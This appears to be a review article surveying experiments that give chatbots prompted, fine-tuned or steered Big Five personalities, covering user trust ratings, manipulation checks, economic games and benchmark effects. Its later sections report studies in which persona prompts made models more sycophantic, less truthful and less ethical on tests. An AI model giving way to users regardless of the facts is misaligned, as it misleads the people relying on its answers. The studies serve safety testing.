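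### Extraversion in a headset and in a debate

Kroczek and colleagues studied how users reacted to Moritz, the virtual character with an extraverted and an introverted version. Forty-six volunteers at a German university put on a headset and sat across a virtual table from him, 23 with each version. In three eight-minute tasks, they made small talk, answered general knowledge questions with his help if they wanted it, and tried to argue him out of preferences, such as liking cats more than dogs.

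On scales from 0 to 100, participants found the extraverted Moritz more likeable (58 vs. 41) and the interaction more pleasant (57 vs. 45). They also said more to him on each topic. They didn't feel significantly closer to him, and they asked both versions for help about equally often. The extraverted version seemed more realistic only in the persuasion task (38 vs. 21).

Kroczek and colleagues counted Moritz's words during the experiment as a manipulation check. The extraverted version used 24.2 words per turn and the introverted one 15.4 (d = 3.30), which they took as proof that the trait prompts had worked. But they had also limited the extraverted version to three sentences and the introverted one to two. If both versions reached their limits and wrote sentences of the same length, the extraverted replies would be 1.5 times as long. The actual ratio was 1.58, so the sentence limits alone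 could explain nearly all the difference.

Eder and colleagues studied extraversion with far more people. Their 1,000 British participants talked for three to five minutes with an extraverted or introverted GPT-5 about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. GPT-5 argued for or against the proposal. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Extraverted | Introverted |
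|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| Satisfaction | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Competence | 3.90 | 3.82 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.63 | 3.58 |

Only the difference in warmth was significant. Participants also took slightly more turns with the extraverted version (6.25 versus 5.68), but their opinions changed by the same amount with both versions. Eder and colleagues report a p-value of .064 for satisfaction. That value probably comes from a regression that includes other terms, because a gap of 0.23 would normally be significant in a plain comparison of two groups of about 500. Users may therefore have been somewhat more satisfied with the extraverted version as well.

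Besides the questionnaire, the team ran 50 conversations with a simulated user, and GPT-5 correctly identified the chatbot's personality in 47 of them. Neither check involved the participants, and Eder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure how much participants experienced the intended trait. The warmth ratings suggest that people noticed some difference, but warmth is closer to agreeableness than to extraversion, and the prompt had also changed agreeableness. If participants hardly noticed that one version was more outgoing, the similar trust ratings are weak evidence about whether extraversion matters for trust.

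### Styles for different tasks

A personality that suits one task may be annoying in another. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and Fu, 2026) tested this with three GPT-4.1 assistants. Titan was extraverted, Europa conscientious and Neptune neutral. Each of the 26 participants used all three, one for each task: planning a trip to Turkey, choosing a smartphone and evaluating claims about a detox diet. The table shows how willing they were to trust the assistant and leave decisions to it.

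| Task | Titan (extraverted) | Europa (conscientious) | Neptune (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | **5.62** | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Shopping | 4.72 | 4.97 | **5.94** |
| Health | 5.12 | **5.53** | 4.58 |

A different assistant came first in each task, and the interaction between task and assistant was significant (p = .037). Participants' comments may explain why. People liked Titan's follow-up questions when they were exploring travel ideas, but one phone shopper wanted "more technical dialogue, less emotions". Another complained that Europa kept asking questions when they wanted quick recommendations.

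Each mean comes from about nine people, and most participants were young men who studied or worked in computing, so the exact ranking may change in a larger study. Abukar and colleagues present the study as exploratory. Still, the study shows why a company shouldn't choose a personality for all its chatbots from a test on one task. Even within travel planning, the results are hard to combine with those of Rahman and Desai, whose high chatbot was set high on four other traits as well as extraversion.

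Abukar and colleagues checked the prompts beforehand with a questionnaire, and afterwards compared the length and pace of the conversations. They told participants about the personalities only at the end. Most said that knowing this didn't change which assistant they preferred, and they strongly favoured being able to choose a style.

### Matching the chatbot to the user

People tend to like others who resemble them, a pattern that psychologists call similarity-attraction. Several of these studies tested whether it extends to chatbots. Rahman and Desai gave each pair of user and chatbot an alignment score:

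alignment = 1 − √[ Σ(pᵢ − cᵢ)² ] / √80

pᵢ is the user's questionnaire score on trait i, and cᵢ is the chatbot's assigned level, coded as 1, 3 or 5. The largest possible distance is √80, so the alignment score runs from 0 to 1. Better-aligned users gave higher ratings on all six scales, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

Alignment depends heavily on which chatbot a person used. Someone with the average traits of the 150 participants would have an alignment score of 0.80 with the medium chatbot, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. Anything that made the medium chatbot better would therefore make alignment look beneficial. After Rahman and Desai controlled for the condition, alignment explained another 2.5% of the variation in trust (p = .049) and no significant share of the other ratings they report. The score also uses the trait levels in the prompt, not the levels users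 perceived. If users saw the low chatbot as fairly kind, it was closer to them than the formula assumes.

Eder and colleagues found something close to the opposite of similarity-attraction. The more introverted the participants were, the lower they rated the introverted chatbot on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction (correlations of 0.18 to 0.26). Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted chatbot similarly. Introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going when the chatbot doesn't help.

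Sharing the user's opinion mattered more for trust than sharing their personality. In an analysis that included both, the standardised effect was 0.22 for opinion and −0.07 for personality. People rated a chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed.

In the much smaller study by Abukar and colleagues, similarity seemed to help. Participants who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to trust Titan over Europa, while those who were more conscientious tended to trust Europa over Titan (p = .019). Rahman and Desai also cite a 2024 study of an academic-advising chatbot by Kuhail and colleagues, in which matching the user's extraversion mattered but matching conscientiousness or agreeableness had no strong effect. The results conflict even for extraversion, the trait with the most evidence, so designers have little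 basis yet for using a questionnaire to choose a chatbot personality for each user.

### What people choose for themselves

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people set a chatbot's personality using eight sliders, each with five positions. The sliders came from earlier research on how to describe GPT-3's personality and don't match the Big Five, although one is neuroticism. The others include serviceability (roughly, how helpful the chatbot is), decency, engagement and vibrancy.

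Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team they had to lead. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could move one slider after every turn.

Most people ended up with a helpful and decent chatbot, but the rest of the profile depended on the task:

- For the nightmare, the most common final profile (58% of participants) was high on serviceability, profoundness, engagement and decency.
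- For the team problem, the most common profile (also 58%) was high only on serviceability and decency.
- For the deadline, participants split. In the largest group (47%), five of the eight dimensions were high. In the next largest (38%), only serviceability was.

They considered neuroticism and instability the least relevant dimensions. These choices don't contradict Rahman and Desai's finding that people preferred the medium chatbot, because participants in that study could only get more warmth along with more of everything else. Users who can adjust each quality separately seem to want some high and others low.

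A quarter of the study's participants (15 of 60) said the sliders had little impact, even though they had moved them themselves and knew what to look for. Others described clear changes in tone. This doesn't show that strong trait prompts go unnoticed, because moving one slider by one step is a much smaller change than going from "extremely silent" to "extremely talkative". But a product with finely graded settings may offer differences that many customers can't detect.

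Participants rated their trust in AI in general at the start and their trust in this chatbot at the end. The second rating was 0.28 points higher on a 5-point scale. The sliders may not be the reason, because the two questionnaires covered different things and no group used the same chatbot with a fixed personality.

### Advisers, tutors and interviewers

Some older studies gave chatbots in these roles different personalities. Kroczek and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Zhou and colleagues with text-based job interviewers, in which people were more willing to confide in an assertive, serious interviewer than in a warm, cheerful one. The interviewers differed on more than one Big Five trait (assertiveness and cheerfulness belong to extraversion, warmth to agreeableness), so it's hard to say which trait made people open up.

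Byeon and colleagues cite a study of academic advisers in which participants found highly conscientious chatbots more competent and trusted them more. They also describe research on mental health chatbots in which a conscientious personality led patients to give longer answers.

Zou and colleagues' experiment, which included both an interviewer and a tutor, suggests that similar studies need to check what users perceive before interpreting the outcome. In guided learning, users found the tutors prompted to be careless about as well organised as the careful ones. If a researcher used prompts like these to test whether students learn more from a well-organised tutor and found no difference, that might only mean that both groups had a well-organised tutor.

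### Whether to ask participants

Researchers disagree about whether users should rate the chatbot's personality. The table compares the evidence from the five experiments that assigned personalities to chatbots.

| Study | Checks on the chatbot | Nearest evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Desai | Its questionnaire answers | Likeability ratings, comments |
| Byeon and colleagues | None apart from readers' ratings | Direct ratings of personality |
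| Kroczek and colleagues | Its questionnaire answers, words per turn | Likeability ratings |
| Eder and colleagues | Its questionnaire answers, a judge model | Warmth ratings |
| Abukar and colleagues | Its questionnaire answers, reply length and number of turns | Trust ratings, comments |

Abukar and colleagues left the question out on purpose, explaining that asking about personality after every conversation would have made the study's purpose obvious. Their worry is reasonable, because each participant used three assistants. Someone who had just rated how sociable Titan was would probably pay attention to how sociable Europa was.

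Hauser and colleagues object to such questions more generally. They argue that a manipulation check can itself act as a treatment by starting a train of thought that participants wouldn't otherwise have had, and that this can strengthen or cancel the effect under study. They consider pilot tests and behavioural measures less risky.

Byeon and colleagues' experiment could have this problem. Participants rated the first chatbot's personality before they judged the credibility of the second and third answers, so by then they knew the researchers were interested in personality. The researchers could test for this by comparing only the first answer each participant read, but that would leave about 13 people for each trait and level, enough to detect only large effects.

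Some conclusions also don't require a check. Rahman and Desai can conclude that their medium prompt led to better ratings than their low prompt, whatever users thought of the chatbot's personality, and a company choosing between those two prompts doesn't need to know more.

Researchers need the check to say that the personality caused the result. It matters most when they find no difference, as Eder and colleagues did for trust, because the trait may have had no effect or users may not have noticed it. Byeon and colleagues expected readers to place the original answers between the high and low ones, and changed their analysis when the check showed otherwise. Rahman and Desai's inverted U depends on users having seen the medium chatbot as between the other two, but their only evidence for this is the chatbot's questionnaire answers.

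In most of these experiments, researchers could have asked participants about the chatbot's personality with little risk. Eder and colleagues' participants each used one chatbot in one short session, so a personality questionnaire at the end couldn't have affected any earlier answer. The same is true of Rahman and Desai's experiment. Even Abukar and colleagues, who objected to asking after every conversation, could have asked about all three assistants in the exit questionnaire, just before revealing the personalities.

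Asking about the chatbot's personality last can also bias the ratings, because someone who has just said that they distrust the chatbot may rate it as disorganised to be consistent. Researchers can avoid this by having a separate pilot sample do the same task with the same chatbots and rate only the personality. These people shouldn't know in advance that they will rate it, or they may notice more than ordinary users do. A pilot shows whether the prompts produce a difference that users can notice, but it can't show whether the people who found the chatbot outgoing were also the ones who trusted it.

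Researchers can also measure reactivity by giving a random half of the participants the personality questions before the other ratings. If both halves trust the chatbot about equally and show similar differences between conditions, the questions probably had little effect on trust.

### Reply length and other traces

Researchers can also compare conversations without asking users questions, by measuring behavioural traces such as the length of the chatbot's replies or the number of turns users take. These can show that two prompts led to different conversations, which is a useful first step because users can't perceive two personalities in identical replies.

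But a difference in length doesn't show which trait caused it. If the outgoing travel planner writes 60% more than the reserved one, the extra words could be small talk (suggesting extraversion), opening hours (suggesting conscientiousness), or repeated warnings about missed trains (suggesting neuroticism).

Reply length and the number of turns can both be ambiguous signs of a chatbot's personality. Byeon and colleagues' highly conscientious answers were much longer than the low-conscientiousness ones. In Abukar and colleagues' study, the conscientious assistant wrote the shortest replies, averaging 90 words against 115 for the neutral assistant and 146 for the extraverted one. Both results are plausible, since a careful assistant may add detail or keep strictly to the point. Eder and colleagues' participants took more turns with the extravert than with the introvert, but Abukar and colleagues'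 participants took fewer with the extraverted assistant (4.19) than with the conscientious one (4.85).

A better check uses several traces that point to different traits, and states before the experiment which of them should change. For an extraversion prompt, a researcher might count small-talk questions as the expected change, and count checks of opening hours and requests for reassurance to rule out other traits. (Byeon and colleagues noticed that their neurotic answers often included "okay?" or "right?".)

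Even well-chosen traces describe only what happened in the conversation, which users may not have noticed. An open question at the end, such as how they would describe the chatbot to a friend, can show what they noticed without suggesting a trait. People who don't know which version each user had can then sort the descriptions by trait. Rahman and Desai already have comments from 114 of their 150 participants that could be used this way, but they analysed them for general themes rather than for each of the Big Five.

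## Behavioural tests and side effects on ability and safety

A travel-planning chatbot prompted to be outgoing may sound livelier than one prompted to be reserved and still recommend the same hotel. A lively tone can show in almost any sentence, but a decision usually has only a few options, and the task, the facts and the model's training may all favour the same one. To test whether prompting changes decisions, researchers give the high-trait and low-trait chatbots a task with a choice they can count, such as accepting or refusing an offer.

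In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) saw decisions change in one half of an experiment and hardly change in the other. They had 17 open models play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to split €40 and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The prompts set the model's selfishness at one of five levels. Selfishness isn't a Big Five trait, but it is close to low agreeableness.

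Proposers could offer half the money or keep €32 for themselves. The share of fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level of selfishness to 17% at the highest. Responders always faced the unfair split, and accepted it 69% of the time at the lowest level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the highest. Although acceptance showed no steady trend, the reasons the models wrote for their choices changed steadily in both roles. The share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%.

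Ferraz and colleagues think personality matters less when the payoffs are explicit, as they are for a responder choosing between €8 and nothing. The responder's choice may also be a poor test of selfishness, because a selfish responder accepts to get the money and a kind one may accept to avoid punishing the proposer. The proposer result has a different weakness, because the prompt for the lowest level described the model as prioritising fairness and cooperation over personal gain, which nearly determines the offer.

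### The Personality Illusion

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested twelve instruction-trained models, ranging from a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They adapted four tasks from psychology:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias.** The model pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
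- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, half of which include invented names, and rates its confidence twice. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score shows whether it changes its answer.

The first test used no trait prompts. It compared the models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour to see whether the two were related in the direction that research on people suggests. For example, people with more self-control should take fewer risks. Depending on the trait, the relationship was in the expected direction in 45% to 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, did clearly better than chance.

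Han and colleagues then added two personas. They expected an agreeable persona to increase sycophancy and one with strong self-regulation to reduce risk-taking. They wrote each persona in three ways and compared it with default prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant".

Their analysis used a model's scores to predict whether its prompt contained the persona. For self-reported agreeableness, the regression coefficients were between 3.6 and 4.4, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 37 to 81. For sycophancy, the coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.32, so the same increase multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.4. The self-regulation persona was also easy to detect from the questionnaire (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9) but not from the card game (−0.14 to 0.20).

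The personas changed self-reports far more reliably than behaviour, although at least one version of the agreeable persona had a statistically significant link with sycophancy. The coefficients measure how well the persona can be identified from the scores, not how many answers changed.

The experiment also tested only prompts for high levels of each trait. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the effect of the agreeableness prompts came from those for low agreeableness, so such a prompt might have changed sycophancy much more.

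### Asking about the specific behaviour

The same seven researchers and one more colleague followed this up in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), testing 11 models on the same four kinds of task. They suspected that the Big Five was too broad, so they also asked the models about the exact behaviour in each task, such as whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. These questions come from the theory of planned behaviour, which treats a person's intention to do something as the most direct influence on whether they do it.

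The table shows how strongly the answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting predicted its behaviour in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
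| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit-bias task and 0.25 with it. The correlation for the bias task was negative because models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers had expected this task to differ from the others, since it measures something people can't fully control.

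Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on the three other tasks, where the best correlation for any trait was 0.07. Of the 88 correlations for individual models, three were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of those three went in the wrong direction.

The results from separate conversations matter more for a company testing a chatbot, because its users will never see the questionnaire. Sycophancy was unpredictable in those conversations. The last column shows a possible reason. Sycophancy changed when the questionnaire was in the conversation, so the questionnaire was influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Hauser and colleagues had warned of the same problem with manipulation checks on people.

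Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 personas, which were varied characters rather than high and low levels of a trait. With personas, self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but behaviour still didn't follow them. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. Nine of the 11 models had shown no reliable link across conversations without personas, and adding personas didn't produce one in any of those nine.

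### Do traits predict single acts in people?

Broad traits only weakly predict single acts in humans too. Kocielnik and colleagues cite evidence that the correlation rarely exceeds about 0.20, so a trait usually accounts for no more than about 4% of the differences in what people do. Intentions about a specific behaviour correlate with that behaviour at about 0.47. Extraverts are more sociable than introverts on average, but knowing that someone is an extravert is little help in predicting whether they will go to a particular party. So it would be unreasonable to dismiss a chatbot's extraversion score because it failed to predict how the chatbot played one card game.

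This is only a partial defence, because the models did worse than people. For example, the correlation between neuroticism and risk-taking was 0.02, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.15) excludes 0.20.

But the test was also harder for the models. A sample of people includes timid and bold individuals, whereas the main comparison used repeated runs of the same model with different temperatures, random seeds and default prompts, and those runs probably differed little in personality. Trait prompts create much larger differences. The most direct way to test whether such a prompt works is to change it and see whether the model's choices change.

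### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The models played 100 games of ten rounds against each of five programmed opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The other two started by cooperating but punished defection, either by copying the model's previous move (tit-for-tat) or by defecting for the rest of the game.

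The team first measured each model's Big Five scores with a questionnaire and put those numbers in its prompt. They then changed one score at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four unchanged.

Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, even the one that always cooperated, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with all five. Setting it to 5 had a smaller effect, as one would expect, since the models already scored about 4.3. It mainly made GPT-4o cooperate more with opponents that defected or played at random, which loses points. The other traits had weaker effects that varied between models. For example, a low extraversion score reduced cooperation in GPT-3.5-turbo, while a high conscientiousness score slightly reduced it in GPT-4o.

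Defecting was a poor strategy for the disagreeable models. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

Sakai and colleagues argue that the models did more than match the prompt to an action, because they adjusted to their opponents. The models did adjust in most conditions, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not when their agreeableness score was 1. In those cases, a simple association between "disagreeable" and "defect" would explain every move.

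In this experiment, just telling the models their own measured scores made all three more cooperative. GPT-5 often defected in the last round when its prompt didn't mention personality, but with its scores in the prompt, it almost always cooperated with the three opponents that would cooperate. If the researchers had used the prompt without scores as their only baseline, they would have confused the effect of a trait's level with the effect of mentioning personality at all.

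These results don't contradict the two earlier studies. Sakai and colleagues both raised and lowered agreeableness, and most of the effect came from lowering it, whereas *The Personality Illusion* only raised it. Cooperating is also close to the meaning of agreeableness, while changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is less directly related to it. Most of the follow-up tested whether self-reports predict behaviour, and they can fail to do so even when a prompt changes both. Sakai and colleagues didn't repeat the questionnaire after changing the scores, so their study doesn't show whether self-reports and decisions changed together.

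Some evidence also suggests that agreeableness predicts cooperation in humans. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Kagel and McGee that found this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It also cites a 2011 study by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which personality predicted people's choices only when they played for real money, and the predictive traits were low neuroticism and high openness.

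### Scores on ability and safety tests

A trait prompt can also change how well a chatbot does its job. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave standard tests to five models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their prompts used the 104-word adjective list with "extremely" before each word. The table compares results for high- and low-conscientiousness prompts, averaged over models and several rewordings of the prompt.

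| Test | What it measures | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Correct answers to exam questions in many subjects | 86% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 80% | 67% |
| ETHICS (commonsense part) | Correct everyday moral judgements | 69% | 55% |
| WMDP (biology part) | Correct answers about hazardous biology | 85% | 82% |
| Sycophancy | How often the model gives way when a user disputes its answer | 29% | 76% |

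Sycophancy changed the most, although it had hardly changed with the agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion*. Among other differences, this test used factual questions and a prompt for the low end of a trait.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, Fitz and colleagues give a d of 1.78 for MMLU, based on scores of 85% and 70%, but their table gives 0.95, based on the scores above. They also report that low conscientiousness lowered the safety test scores of three of the models by 20 to 40 percentage points. The averages in the table show drops of at most 14 points in accuracy.

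Other traits had smaller effects, measured against a neutral prompt. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points (GPT-4.1) to 9.4 points (Llama 3). High neuroticism lowered Llama-3-70B's score on the commonsense part of ETHICS by 10.5 points but affected GPT-4.1 much less. A prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered the same ethics score by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Llama-3-70B, while scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by less than 3 points.

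The chatbot may have given wrong answers just because it was obeying the low-conscientiousness prompt, which used words such as "negligent" and "irresponsible". These answers therefore don't establish that careless chatbots are less safe. The study didn't test milder wording. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a lower score on it is, if anything, safer.

Even if the model is only obeying the prompt, the effect matters to safety testers because anyone who can write a system prompt can use these adjectives. Fitz and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests with unpleasant personas. They also found that a prompt asking for a middle level of all five traits did no harm and slightly improved some scores, such as GPT-4.1's on TruthfulQA (up 3.9 points).

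The effects may not be due to the named trait alone. Fitz and colleagues gave the prompted models a 300-item questionnaire. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores moved from its baseline, converted to points on the 1 to 5 scale.

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | −0.6 | **−2.9** | −0.5 | −1.3 | +1.4 |
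| Low extraversion | −2.2 | −1.4 | **−2.4** | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Low agreeableness | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | **−3.1** | 0.0 |
| High neuroticism | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 | **+2.4** |

The low-extraversion prompt lowered openness almost as much as it lowered extraversion. The low-conscientiousness prompt also made the model describe itself as more anxious and less kind, and either change could affect how it responds to a user who disagrees.

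### Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering

Developers who can access a model's internals can also change its personality by fine-tuning or activation steering. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its parameters. Researchers usually find those numbers by recording the activity for high-trait and low-trait text and subtracting one average from the other.

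Handa and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their prompts contained example answers for all five traits, so they gave the models more information than a list of adjectives would. The unmodified models' test scores varied between runs, so the team measured each method against the baseline from its own run. For example, if the baseline scored 60% in the prompting run and 52% in the steering run, a prompted score of 55% would be a 5-point loss and a steered score of 50% would be a 2-point loss. Comparing scores within a run prevents a low-scoring run from making a method look worse than it is, but the raw scores of two methods aren't comparable.

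The table averages the published differences over the five traits. A classifier scored the target trait from 0 to 1. GAIA tests AI assistants on practical tasks. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model and method | Target trait | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompting | +0.69 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | +0.74 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma, steering | +0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| LLaMA, prompting | +0.65 | −2 | −2 |
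| LLaMA, fine-tuning | +0.75 | −1 | +2 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest personality but reduces ability more than prompting does, but their results only partly support this. Fine-tuning's lead comes entirely from agreeableness, where it gained 0.97 on Gemma and 0.95 on LLaMA, compared with 0.50 and 0.32 for prompting. Prompting did slightly better on average on the other four traits. Both methods lost about the same amount on MMLU, and fine-tuning did clearly worse only on GAIA with Gemma. The classifier also judged answers to test questions from the dataset used for fine-tuning, which may have favoured that method.

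Steering was the weakest and most damaging method. Steering Gemma towards agreeableness lowered its MMLU score by 45 points. Unless Gemma started with at least 70%, this put it below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. Steering also had the most erratic effects on a test of social stereotypes, changing scores by almost 30 points in one direction for two traits and by 22 points in the other direction for a third.

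Better steering can avoid some of this damage. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. For each trait in an 8-billion-parameter model, they picked the features that differed most between high-trait and low-trait text, then searched for the steering strength that best balanced personality against MMLU accuracy. Steering more strongly than that made the text incoherent.

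Judges saw pairs of journal entries, one steered and one not, and picked the entry that showed more of the trait. A set of 20 pairs counted as correct if the judge chose the steered entry more than 80% of the time. For conscientiousness and neuroticism, over 90% of sets were correct for both people and judge models. For openness, only 30% were correct for people and 50% for models. Openness was also hard to change with prompting and fine-tuning, so the difficulty probably isn't specific to one method.

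Steering can change decisions as well as style. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes steering a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Sakai and colleagues' summary, steering the model towards more agreeableness and conscientiousness made it cooperate more but made it easier to exploit, which lowered its total score. This suggests that the link between agreeableness and cooperation doesn't depend on the word "agreeableness" appearing in the prompt.

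Researchers have also built larger sets of dialogues labelled by trait, such as BIG5-CHAT, for fine-tuning. Fitz and colleagues suggest testing whether training on text grounded in human data gives more stable personalities than their prompts do.

Spillover onto other traits is the least studied part of the comparison. Prompts can cause a lot of it, as they did in GPT-4.1, but Handa and colleagues' main comparison covers only the target trait. Courtis and Hu didn't measure spillover either, though they expect their method to affect other traits. They also note that steered and prompted text are hard to compare because prompting necessarily changes the model's input. A fair test of spillover would first adjust all three methods until they moved the target trait by the same amount, since a method that barely changes extraversion will probably have little effect on agreeableness too.
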